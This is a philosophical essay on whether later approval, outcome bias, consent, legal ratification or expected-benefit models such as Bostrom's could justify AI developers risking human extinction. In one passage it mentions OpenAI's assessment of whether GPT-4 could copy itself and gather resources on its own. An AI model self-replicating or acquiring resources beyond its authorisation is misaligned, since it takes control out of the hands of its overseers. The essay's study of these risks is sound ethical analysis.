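Some philosophers give success a larger role. Bernard Williams, whose view Wallace rejects, uses the example of a painter he calls Gauguin in his essay *Moral Luck* (reproduced on the website Information Philosopher). Gauguin cares about the family he leaves but thinks that only another life will let him become a real painter. Williams argues that only success can justify the choice. Gauguin has a basis for thinking he was right to go only if he turns out to be a great painter.

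Williams doubts that any moral rule could have settled, before Gauguin left, whether he was justified in leaving. A rule that lets great artists neglect their families is no use to someone who doesn't yet know whether he is a great artist. A rule that lets people do so if they are convinced of their own greatness would reward self-delusion. The rule could require the conviction to be reasonable, but Williams asks whether Gauguin was then supposed to consult professors of art.

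How Gauguin fails also matters. If he injures himself on the way to Tahiti and never paints again, he has left his family for nothing, but he never learns whether he was wrong about his talent. Only failing as a painter would prove him wrong. Similarly, a war that destroyed the world's data centres could end the developers' project without showing that they had been wrong about AI, whereas their AI killing everyone would show that they had been.

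Williams thinks a successful Gauguin can't regret leaving his family, because he looks back from a life that gets much of its meaning from his success. The fourteen-year-old's later love for her son puts her in a similar position, but it did not make her decision a good one.

Even if Gauguin succeeds, he has no right to expect his family to accept his justification. Williams makes a similar point about politicians who achieve something worthwhile by cheating or injuring people. The rest of us may accept their justification, but the victims may properly refuse it, and Williams thinks it is patronising to tell them that they are too closely involved to judge the matter as a whole. People in 2100 would be like visitors to a gallery, who have reason to be glad that Gauguin left. Someone who objected to the risk in 2026 and had to bear it anyway is more like his wife, who still has a legitimate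 complaint however much the visitors enjoy the paintings.

Williams is stricter about people who gamble with what belongs to others. A trustee may not bet the money of the infants he looks after, even if all the profits will go to them, and winning doesn't answer the objection. He might be entitled to make the same bet with his own money. This rules out the father's trip to the slot machines, and the trustee seems a better comparison for AI developers than the painter. Nobody appointed the developers as trustees, but that hardly gives them more freedom to gamble.

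### Deciding before the result is known

In *Moral Luck* (1979), an essay that began as a reply to Williams, Nagel argues that we often judge people partly by results they couldn't control, which he calls moral luck. If a driver hasn't had his brakes checked recently and can't stop in time when a child runs into the road, he will blame himself for a death. If no child appears, he seems only a little careless, although he was equally negligent in both cases.

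Political gambles are similar. Nagel thinks that if the American Revolution had been a bloody failure, its leaders would still have made a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped bring on their compatriots. Someone who starts a violent revolution against an authoritarian regime knows in advance that it will be justified if it succeeds, and that they will be responsible for pointless suffering if it fails.

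Revolutions are probably the best precedent for AI developers, because revolutionaries also risk the lives of people who never agreed to it. But Nagel says some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right". He doesn't explain how to recognise them, but a one in ten chance of killing everyone is a strong candidate. Unlike human extinction, a failed revolution also leaves people who can blame its leaders and try something else.

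Nagel also disagrees with Williams about what Gauguin's success can change. If success affects whether Gauguin acted rightly, anyone could have said beforehand that leaving would be justified if he became a great painter and unforgivable if he didn't. If it affects only how Gauguin feels about his own life, those feelings may not be moral.

Suppose a developer in 2026 similarly says, "If we build it and it goes well, we'll be justified, and if it kills everyone, it will be unforgivable." She may be right, but this can't help her decide, because she could say it whether the risk was 1% or 90%. To decide, she needs to know the odds, what people stand to gain or lose, and what else she could do. She is then judging the gamble on what is known today, not on the justification that success might bring later. Williams would agree that she can hope for that justification but can't yet use it as permission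 to go ahead, since he calls Gauguin's justification "essentially retrospective".

### How people grade decisions

Later judges could avoid this problem if they ignored the result and asked only what the developers knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people can do this. They asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students read several versions, in which either the man or his physician chose the operation and it either succeeded or killed him.

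The students had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, and were told to rate the thinking behind the decision. They still rated decisions higher when things went well, by an average of 0.70 points across seven matched pairs. In another experiment, 40 students rated people's choices between simple bets on a roulette wheel, this time on a scale from −30 to 30.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication in which 692 people read the bypass case online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure.

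| Study | Decision | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician chooses the bypass | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient chooses the bypass | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Baron and Hershey (scale of −30 to 30) | Man takes an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician chooses the bypass | 1.81 | 0.45 |
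| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient chooses the bypass | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In the replication, the gap between success and failure was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. Both effects are substantial for psychology, but they come from a single medical story.

Knowing that results shouldn't matter doesn't seem to prevent the bias. Baron and Hershey asked their last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, but had still rated successes higher. In the replication, only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and they also gave successful decisions higher ratings (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought outcomes should count, so their ratings may reflect a considered view like Nagel's rather than a mistake.

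Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. If we don't know what a surgeon knew, a patient's death is some evidence that she missed something. Similarly, humanity's survival would be some evidence that the risk from AI had been lower than people feared. Baron and Hershey stated the odds, which removed this reason for judging by results. But when people estimate the odds themselves, knowing the result may mislead them. Kneer and Skoczen's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2022) reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. People who learned of a harmful outcome thought harm had been more probable than people who learned of a neutral one did. They also judged the person responsible more negligent and more to blame.

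The evidence about moral ratings is less consistent. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment in which chance results had affected how ethical people thought a decision was, but their main analysis did not confirm the original finding (*Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*). People might therefore be better at ignoring luck when they judge whether a decision was ethical than when they judge how good it was. Endorsing a gamble with other people's lives involves both judgements.

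The researchers could measure the bias because they collected ratings of failures as well as successes. If a failed gamble on AI would kill everyone, anyone who judges it afterwards will know that it succeeded. Outcome bias would then push only towards approval, and nobody could correct for it by asking people who had seen the gamble fail.

Caution may get less credit than it deserves. Baron and Hershey's students also rated people who had turned down a bet and taken the certain money. On average, they rated the same refusal about five points higher when they learned that the bet would have lost. If governments hold AI back, people will probably never find out whether this avoided a catastrophe, so they won't give the governments that extra credit.

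### The Trinity test

The first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, shows how hard it can be to recover what people knew before a gamble. Some Manhattan Project physicists had worried that the heat of the explosion could make atomic nuclei in the air react with one another, and that these reactions might release enough heat to spread through the whole atmosphere. According to the writer Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton thought work on the bomb should stop if there were even the slightest chance of this. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the remark that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance.

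The physicists did the main calculations before the test. Edward Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, another of the project's physicists, recalled that Konopinski had shown it was "incredibly impossible" to set the atmosphere on fire. Further calculations by Bethe and Teller seemed to support this. The central argument was that heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it, so the reactions would die out instead of spreading.

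The test went ahead in July 1945. James Conant, one of the leaders of American wartime research, was surprised by how large and long the flash was. He later wrote that he immediately thought the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility people at the site had joked about a few minutes earlier.

The best-known report on the question, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, the year after the test. Inside Science quotes their finding that no self-propagating chain of reactions was "likely to be started", whatever the temperature. The physicists were uneasy about the narrow safety margin at extreme temperatures. But only bombs much larger than any then under consideration could produce such temperatures, and the physicists thought that even then a further loss of energy would make a chain reaction in air impossible. They still called for more work, because the argument was complex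 and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Häggström writes that the project went ahead despite this reservation, but the report was written the year after the test, so the people who approved the test couldn't have read it. The physicists may well have had the same doubts in 1945, because the report draws on their earlier work, but its last sentence doesn't prove that they did. It does show that they didn't think the test had settled the matter, since they asked for more work after several nuclear bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere.

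Today I Found Out describes the calculations as removing any lingering doubts before the test, whereas Häggström sees the test as a striking precedent for risking everyone's life on AI. Which view is right depends on how strong the physicists' case was in July 1945. If the calculations left a wide margin of safety, we can endorse the decision to go ahead, at least regarding the risk to the atmosphere, for reasons the physicists already had. If serious doubts remained, our survival doesn't make the decision any better.

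Häggström seems to judge the physicists more harshly than the surviving record warrants, because they had a physical argument against ignition and had checked it. It is still hard to say how confident they were. After the war, Time reported Bethe telling a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely", which is weaker than his later "incredibly impossible". He may have become surer because physicists learned more over the next few decades, or because no nuclear explosion had ignited either one.

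Nobody has a comparable argument for AI, and some of the people building it put the risk at one in ten or more. Häggström finds a closer parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The report concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but added that more research was needed to fully understand these risks. Here the order is clear, because OpenAI published that reservation when it released the model.

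### One gamble and thirty-five

Even if later people looked carefully at what the developers knew and endorsed the gamble, they might not endorse the next one. Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction he would accept from AI, is 2%, which amounts to an expected 160 million deaths among the eight billion people alive.

Häggström agrees that the acceptable risk can't be zero. Even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as wrong turns in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He also hesitates to rely on averages when the chances are tiny. A one in a million risk of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average, which he takes very seriously but doesn't think automatically rules out taking the risk. He doesn't give his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.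 He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

Häggström describes Aaronson's 2% as covering the continued development of AI as a whole, so he warns against allowing another 2% for each release. If each gamble carries an independent risk *r*, the chance of surviving *n* gambles is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 2% each, that chance is 50.3% after 34 gambles and 49.3% after 35.

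| Risk each time | Chance of surviving 10 gambles | Chance of surviving 35 | Gambles until survival falls below one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 693 |
| 1% | 90% | 70% | 69 |
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 35 |
| 10% | 35% | 2.5% | 7 |

To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, developers would have to limit each one to about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

Real releases are unlikely to be independent. If all 35 models were safe or dangerous for exactly the same reason, surviving the first would mean surviving the rest, and the total risk would stay at 2%. The actual total is probably somewhere between 2% and the total for independent releases. But developers can't assume that one safe release makes the next one safe, because each new model is usually more capable than the last and could be dangerous in ways that earlier models were not.

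Later approval wouldn't show that the risks were adding up. After each release, the survivors could look back, see a 2% risk and a good result, and approve. Each approval might be reasonable for a single gamble, but a policy of making 35 such releases would be more likely than not to kill everyone.

For ordinary choices that we make for ourselves, Williams follows the philosopher D. A. J. Richards in saying that regretting how we decided means resolving to think better next time. If we stand by how we decided, we would decide the same way again. We can ask the daughter with the college fund whether she would be happy for her father to take the $80,000 back to the slot machines. If the idea horrifies her, she is relieved about the first trip but doesn't endorse the way he makes decisions.

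Someone could consistently endorse one gamble on AI and refuse a second if the reasons for the first no longer applied. Aaronson accepts a 2% risk partly because AI might save us from other threats. If the first gamble removed those threats, he would have much less reason to take another. If the threats remained, the survivors would have gained less from the first gamble than he had hoped.

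## Whose approval could count: adults, children and people not yet born

Developers who gamble with AI now may impose the risk on one set of people and later get most of their approval from another. Anyone old enough to vote in 2026 would be over 90 in 2100, so unless AI greatly lengthens lives, most people surveyed about the gamble that year will have been children in 2026 or not yet born. But if AI kills everyone within a decade, which Hubinger thinks has a more than 10% chance of happening, nearly all the victims will be people alive today.

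### Adults who can say no

Adults can answer for themselves now. Dougherty, whose view of refusals Sun discusses, asks why their present answer should count for more than one they gave earlier. For example, Alfred has wanted an earring for years and asks you to pierce his ear, but on the day he worries that he isn't cool enough to wear one and calls it off. You still may not pierce his ear, even though you know that he always loses his nerve and regains it afterwards, and so will later tell you that it would have been fine to go ahead.

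Dougherty thinks that explaining this by Alfred's autonomy, his right to run his own life, assumes what it should prove. Alfred made both last week's decision and today's, so following either one would let him govern himself. A promise, by contrast, holds Alfred to his earlier decision, since he can't cancel it just by changing his mind.

Dougherty argues that we are better off with a rule that puts present refusals first than with one that makes consent as binding as a promise, partly because people make mistakes when they consent. For example, Antonio, deeply in love, tells his boyfriend that he may enter his home whenever he likes. They later become bitter enemies, and Antonio needs to be able to withdraw his permission. If present refusals come first, some people will lose their nerve and miss something good, but Dougherty thinks unwanted access to our bodies and homes is worse. The rule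 is also easier to follow. You can ask the person in front of you what they want, whereas working out what they meant last week depends on memory, and someone who wants to ignore a refusal can exploit that uncertainty.

Dougherty's rule officially covers only conflicts with past consent. He finds talk of future consent somewhat suspect, but in a footnote he invites readers who believe in it to extend his rule. His reasons apply easily to future approval of AI risks. He points out that a rule based on future consent would often be hard to use because the future is hard to predict, and AI developers would have to predict it over decades. If we should worry more about intrusions than about missed benefits, we should worry far more when the intrusion is a risk of death than when it is a pierced ear.

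Dougherty also discusses a case invented by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which the sirens' song leaves Odysseus calm and rational but makes him want to stay. He asks his sailors to untie him, and Dougherty thinks they should, even though Odysseus had ordered them not to. When Egan presented the case at a philosophy conference, the audience voted 27 to 10 that the sailors could keep Odysseus tied up. Neither answer helps the argument from future approval. If Dougherty is right, what someone wants at the time decides what others may do to them, even if they wanted something else before. If the majority is right, it is probably because a preference that comes from a song deserves less weight, and the same could be true of preferences that come from living with AI.

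A refusal can sometimes be overridden. Bethany forbids you to cross her lawn because she wrongly thinks you stole her garden gnome. You can prove that someone else took it, so you know she will later say you could have crossed. Her later approval doesn't entitle you to cross, but Dougherty thinks you may cross if a violent mob is chasing you. An AI developer might say that disease puts all of us in a similar emergency. This may be her best argument, but its strength depends on how much AI would help and how dangerous it is, not on whether people would later approve.

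An adult who objects in 2026 and is delighted in 2060 would be in Alfred's position. Descendants' thanks are even less relevant to a refusal, because they come from someone else. Dougherty assumes that Alfred can't consent on Bethany's behalf, and her descendants can't either. Suppose Bethany won't let you turn her lawn into an orchard, although the granddaughter who will inherit it would love the trees. That might be a good reason for Bethany to reconsider. But if you plant the trees anyway, her granddaughter's thanks won't resolve Bethany's complaint against you.

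### Children and the parental wager

Children most closely fit Dworkin's idea that parents wager on their child later recognizing that they were right. A six-year-old faces the same risk from AI as her parents but is too young to competently accept or refuse it. If AI goes well, she will be 80 in 2100 and can judge the decision for herself. Any approval would then come from the same person who bore the risk.

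Anyone who bets on a child's later approval still needs standing, meaning the right to decide for her. Howard concentrates on parents partly to set this question aside, though she mentions that outsiders are bad at predicting a child's gratitude. Madison may one day be glad that her parents made her take classes for a college entrance exam, but she might not be glad if her friend's parents had forced her to. Bad predictions can't be the whole problem, because even if the friend's parents were certain that Madison would thank them, they would have no right to drive her to the classes against her own parents' wishes.

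Parents have standing to decide for a small child mostly for reasons unrelated to predicting what she will later approve of. Somebody has to decide for her, and they have taken on the job of raising her. They live with the results, and she can hold them to account for decades. We also expect them to decide for her sake, and we think others should step in when they do something like break her legs for the circus. An AI company has no such relationship with other people's children. It will never meet most of them, and it hopes to make money by taking the risk.

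The law makes similar demands on agents, people who act for someone else with that person's agreement. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of the American rules, an agent must act loyally for the person they represent and must not represent the other side in dealings with that person. The person can agree to exceptions, but only after the agent has disclosed the material facts. These rules weren't written for parents or for AI companies deciding about children. But a company that claimed to represent the world's children while selling AI would have a conflict of interest, and no child could consent to it.

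Governments, as well as parents, can make decisions for children. They require schooling, and sometimes vaccination, even when parents object. A legislature might therefore have the standing to accept some risk from AI on children's behalf, and could license a company to act within limits. The company's permission would then come from the legislature's decision, which people could contest before the company acted. A developer may also have some standing to take risks for her own daughter, but a superintelligence that endangered her daughter would endanger other people too.

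Howard's comparison requires whoever decides to consider the child's attitudes in every relevant future, including those in which AI kills her and those in which she dies because a cure came too late. Suppose that building AI soon has a 10% chance of killing a particular six-year-old, while a delay has a 1% chance of leading to her death. If she grows up, the chance that she will approve of the choice made is 95% if AI was built soon and 90% if it was delayed.

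| What happens to the child | AI soon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| She grows up and approves | 85.5% | 89.1% |
| She grows up and objects | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| She dies because of the decision | 10% | 1% |

A proxy deciding for a child would choose to build AI soon if he counted only the futures in which she grows up, because her approval would be higher and she would be less likely to object. If he also counts the futures in which she dies, delay looks better for both approval and survival. The numbers in this example are invented, but a twenty-year delay would probably harm a typical child much less than it would harm her grandparents, because she is likely to be alive when it ends.

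The comparison could easily be reversed for a child with a fatal disease. Many parents would accept an operation with a one in ten chance of death for a child who would otherwise die, but hardly any would accept it to give a healthy child a better life.

It is doubtful that a proxy can consent for a baby at all. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, follows the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who think a proxy can decide as the patient would have decided only if the patient was once competent and the proxy knows what they wanted. A baby has never been competent, so her guardian can only do what seems best for her. Gunderson says consent then "drops out of the picture".

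### People not yet born

Gunderson is mainly interested in germ-line genetic engineering, which changes DNA that people pass on to their descendants. Some critics object that future generations haven't consented to it. He thinks this objection is confused, because a person who doesn't exist can't give consent today or fail to give it. The right to refuse medical treatment belongs to people who are in some sense able to consent.

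Gunderson adds that the objection would have absurd results. It would require us to let a child be born with Tay-Sachs, a devastating genetic disease, because the child had not agreed to our preventing it. He also cites the bioethicist Søren Holm, who notes that people often make decisions with large effects on their descendants, such as which country to live in, and nobody thinks these decisions need the descendants' consent.

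This seems right, and it removes one objection to AI, that people born in 2090 haven't agreed to what developers are doing. Developers still need to worry about harming people who will be born. If someone buries a time bomb that kills a four-year-old ten years later, it is no defence that she didn't exist when they buried it. The same would apply to a child born in 2028 whom AI killed in 2035.

Gunderson rejects subsequent consent just as firmly. Consent allows someone to do what would otherwise be wrong, and he thinks it must come before the act. In an example he takes from Kasachkoff, if a thief takes your property and you later approve, your approval doesn't turn the theft into borrowing. A right would also protect you very little if others could infringe it and then wait to see whether you waived it.

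Gunderson's case therefore weakens the argument from future approval more than it supports it. He rejects the complaint that future people haven't consented, but he also denies that their later consent could give permission. A developer could accept his first point and still agree with Chwang that later consent can give permission. Chwang's defence would then have to work for people who weren't alive when the risks were taken.

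Gunderson also thinks we can rarely predict what future generations will approve of, because we don't know how their culture and technology will change or how today's moral debates will end. He cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's observation that even a better memory can be a curse for someone with things to forget. Gunderson is too pessimistic about some benefits. Hardly anyone will regret not having Tay-Sachs, and a cure for cancer should be nearly as popular. It is much harder to predict whether people will approve of someone having risked extinction to get the cure.

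Gunderson would rather we protected what he calls moral autonomy, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Genetic engineering that helped people control violent urges would enhance this ability, while engineering that deadened their empathy would damage it. In his view, we should leave later people able to act as moral agents, whatever they turn out to value. If we extend this idea to AI, developers have to ask how likely it is that there will be any people, and whether those people will still make their own moral decisions in the world AI creates, but they don't have to forecast whether anyone will thank them.

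### Ratification in law

The law does allow some approval to apply retroactively, which lawyers call ratification. Suppose a friend agrees in your name to buy a boat, without your authority. If you adopt the deal when you find out, the law treats you as if you had authorised it from the start. In *Ratification*, DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement of Agency, calls the doctrine useful in practice but "somewhat ragged" in theory.

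Defenders of later approval can cite ratification as a precedent. When courts enforce a ratified contract, they let approval change the status of an earlier act, although Van De Veer found it mysterious that consent could do this. But courts also impose conditions, which future generations would find difficult to meet.

The person who ratifies must have existed at the time of the act. In the classic case, *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), the promoters of a hotel company agreed in January to buy £900 worth of stock on its behalf, but the company didn't legally exist until 20 February. It adopted the agreement, then collapsed before paying for the goods, which the hotel had already used up. When the seller sued the promoters, they argued that the company had taken over the debt. The court made them pay because no company had existed in January for them to represent, and one formed later couldn't release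 them by ratifying the deal.

Australia's High Court later interpreted the promoters' liability more narrowly, as Emmett explains in *Preincorporation Contracts*. In the court's view, the promoters had to pay because both sides knew the company did not exist yet and must have meant the agreement to bind somebody. But Emmett had no doubt that the company itself couldn't ratify the agreement. People born in 2090 are in the same position as the hotel company, so under this rule they couldn't ratify a decision that developers made in 2026, and the developers would remain responsible for it.

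DeMott explains that American law requires a person to have legal capacity only when they ratify, so an adult could adopt a contract that someone else had made for them when they were a child. English and Scottish law also require capacity at the time of the original act. DeMott thinks this stricter rule is unwarranted for individuals because it could let the other party escape a bargain it had accepted.

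Ratification also requires that the person who acted did so, or claimed to do so, on behalf of whoever ratifies. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a lawsuit over an unlawful advertising text message. The court held that the defendant companies couldn't have ratified the message because its sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be. Hoping to benefit future generations doesn't make AI developers their agents.

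Future people have a better chance of meeting the knowledge condition than any other. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for American juries, requires a deliberate decision by someone who knows all the relevant events. Future people would have to know how large the developers thought the risk was and what else they could have done. They might learn this from honest records. They would also have to approve of the decision itself, and enjoying its results may not be enough. In one case DeMott describes, a lawyer settled a client's claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. An insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by doing so, but the court held that this did not clearly follow.

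Under the California Code, a person can ratify some acts by keeping what they gained from them, once they know what happened. This is reasonable for a boat you could send back, but people can't return the world they grew up in. Under the same code, ratifying part of an indivisible transaction ratifies the whole. If the cure for cancer and the risk of extinction came from one decision, future people couldn't ratify the cure without also ratifying the risk. In this respect, ratification is much closer to endorsement than to gladness.

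Timing matters because the person who ratifies has the benefit of hindsight. DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option. You can wait to see whether boat prices rise and adopt your friend's deal only if it has become a bargain. The Restatement limits this advantage by ruling out ratification once it would be unfair to third parties, for example because the seller has already withdrawn. Under English law, however, a later ratification can override the seller's withdrawal.

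California law goes further in protecting other people. Under section 2313 of its Civil Code, which dates from 1872, nobody can retroactively validate an unauthorised act to the detriment of third persons without their consent. If we apply the same principle to AI, the people who refused the risk in 2026 are third persons, and their descendants, no matter how well informed, couldn't validate taking that risk to the detriment of those who refused it.

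People may also go along with an unauthorised act only because they have to. Suppose someone lends your money without permission, the borrower goes bankrupt, and you file a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what you can. DeMott explains that, in American law, filing that claim doesn't release the person who lent the money from liability to you. Similarly, people in 2100 might keep relying on AI because switching it off would be disastrous, without giving up any complaint against those who built it.

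These rules don't settle the moral question, partly because legislatures can change them. South Africa's *Companies Act, 1973* (1973) let a company ratify written contracts that its founders had made before it existed. According to Australian Contract Law's *Corporations Act 2001 (Cth)*, Australia now allows this too, if the company ratifies within an agreed or reasonable time. So the rule in *Kelner v Baxter* can't prove that the approval of people not yet born is morally worthless, and a new law letting them ratify the development of AI wouldn't prove that their approval was enough. The supplier in *Kelner v Baxter* had agreed to sell his goods, and the only question was who should pay, whereas people who object to the risk from AI haven't agreed to it.

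Ratification works differently when the original act wronged someone else. DeMott says it matters in the United States largely because it makes employers answer for their employees' wrongs. If a shop's security guard beats up a customer and the owner later adopts what he did, the owner can become liable too, and the customer keeps the claim against the guard. If descendants could ratify a gamble with other people's lives in this way, they would share the developers' responsibility for it.

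## Expected benefit and the consent of people alive now

Developers wouldn't need anyone's later approval if the likely benefits to people alive today already justified the risk. Bostrom (2026) makes a detailed case of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks how long people alive now can expect to live if developers launch superintelligence soon, later or never. He never appeals to gratitude, so he avoids the dilemma over whether later approval adds anything to the reasons we already have.

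### Risky surgery for a fatal illness

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like having a bypass operation for severe heart disease than like playing Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months. The operation might kill him, but if it works, he gains many healthier years. Here all of us are the patient, because disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

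Surgery is a better comparison than Russian roulette in one respect. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, but everyone alive today will eventually die. The surgery comparison exaggerates the urgency, though, because Bostrom's patient has months left and the average person has about 40 years.

Bostrom counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. He says existential risk would become a central concern if we also counted future generations, but he leaves that analysis for later work. When he counted future people in an influential earlier essay, he argued that preventing extinction is far more valuable than speeding up technology.

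His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Suppose that success would keep everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises the average person's life expectancy when:

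(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *p* is below about 97%. For the general formula, let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality, when:

*p* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The table shows the highest risk that passes this test.

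| Life expectancy after success | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |

The 97% threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. But even if success added only 20 years to the average person's life, the threshold would be 33%, well above the 10% that Hubinger and Nanda gave as the minimum risk.

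### The best time to launch

Developers could also wait while researchers make AI safer, though people would die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed fraction *g* each year. If *s* = −ln(1 − *g*), the risk after *t* years is *p*₀ × e^(−*st*), and the delay that gives people the longest life expectancy is:

*t* = (1 ÷ *s*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *s*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

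If the answer is zero or negative, launching immediately is best.

Bostrom sets *m*₀, the annual chance of dying, at 1/40, or 2.5%. Suppose the risk from launching is 50% today and falls by 5% a year, to 47.5% after the first year. The best time to launch is then after 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, but the average person would have a 1.7% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded.

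These figures assume that a year of life in the distant future is as valuable as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate, written ρ. Discounting shrinks the value of centuries of extra life but barely reduces the loss from dying soon. In the formula, (*m*₀ + *s*) becomes (*m*₀ + ρ + *s*), which makes the best delay longer. The table gives the best delay in several cases, with the risk at launch in brackets.

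| Risk today | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay without discounting | Best delay with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | None (10%) | None (10%) |
| 20% | 20% | 3.2 years (10%) | 3.7 years (9%) |
| 50% | 1% | None (50%) | 29 years (37%) |
| 50% | 5% | 8.8 years (32%) | 15.3 years (23%) |
| 50% | 20% | 7.3 years (10%) | 7.8 years (9%) |

When safety research makes little progress, waiting reduces the risk so little that, without discounting, it is best to launch immediately even at a 50% risk. With a 3% discount rate, this no longer holds, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom points out that discounting can have the opposite effect if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

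If the risk is 10% today, launching immediately is best without discounting unless the risk would fall by at least about 20% a year. But this result assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, or 200 million, which overstates the deaths during short delays. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The current rate is lower than 2.5% because most of the average person's risk of dying comes late in their remaining 40 years. With a death rate of 0.8%, waiting is better than launching immediately if the risk would fall by at least about 6% a year. This correction matters most for short delays, because the death rate would rise as the people alive today grew older.

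In his more elaborate models, Bostrom separates two periods: the time before developers have a system capable of superintelligence, and the time between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after they build the system, because researchers can then study it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The length of the pause could depend on safety tests, but he notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

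He also warns that pausing could backfire. A pause that came too early might make people less willing to accept one later, and a badly enforced ban could drive development underground or to less cooperative countries. A temporary ban might also become permanent, and then nobody would ever get the benefits.

### What the model doesn't show

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Under the simple model's assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, but he has said online that the model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable.

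People can reasonably refuse a gamble that raises their life expectancy. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately, which leaves life expectancy unchanged, even with a small bonus. In some models he therefore gives each extra year of life a little less value than the one before. But his middle setting, based on health economics, lowers the 97% threshold only to about 93% if we don't discount. Someone with 40 years left and this attitude to risk would accept a coin flip between dying today and living another 105 years. Many healthy people would surely refuse, so the setting probably understates how cautious they are.

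Life expectancy is also an average, so a rise in it can hide who loses. In a footnote, Bostrom says that *p* could stand for the expected share of people who die. One reader pointed out online that the simple model would then favour killing 97% of people for certain if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat going out and killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. His reply is fair, but those reasons concern what people are permitted to do to one another, which his model doesn't cover.

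### One operation for everyone

A surgeon needs a patient's consent even when an operation would clearly lengthen his life. Bostrom's heart patient weighs the odds, his tolerance for risk and the chance that a better surgeon will come along, and decides for himself. If he would rather have a few quiet months at home, the surgeon can't operate. A developer who launches superintelligence is more like a surgeon who operates on everyone in the hospital at once, so that they all recover or all die.

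The patients would disagree about when to operate even if they agreed on the odds. Suppose the risk is 30% today and would fall by 10% a year. Bostrom's formula implies that an 80-year-old woman with eight years left should want the launch immediately, while a 20-year-old man with 60 years left should want to wait almost eight years, until the risk is 13%. Someone with the average 40 years left should want to wait four and a half. If developers chose the average person's date, the woman would have a 43% chance of dying before then, and the man would face a 19% risk. Her consent couldn't authorise them to risk his life, and if they waited as long as he wanted, she could die before the launch.

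Bostrom recognises this conflict. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He adds that if we give extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of social welfare do, the best date for the world as a whole is probably earlier. This may be a good argument about how to share benefits and risks, but it doesn't establish who has the right to impose them.

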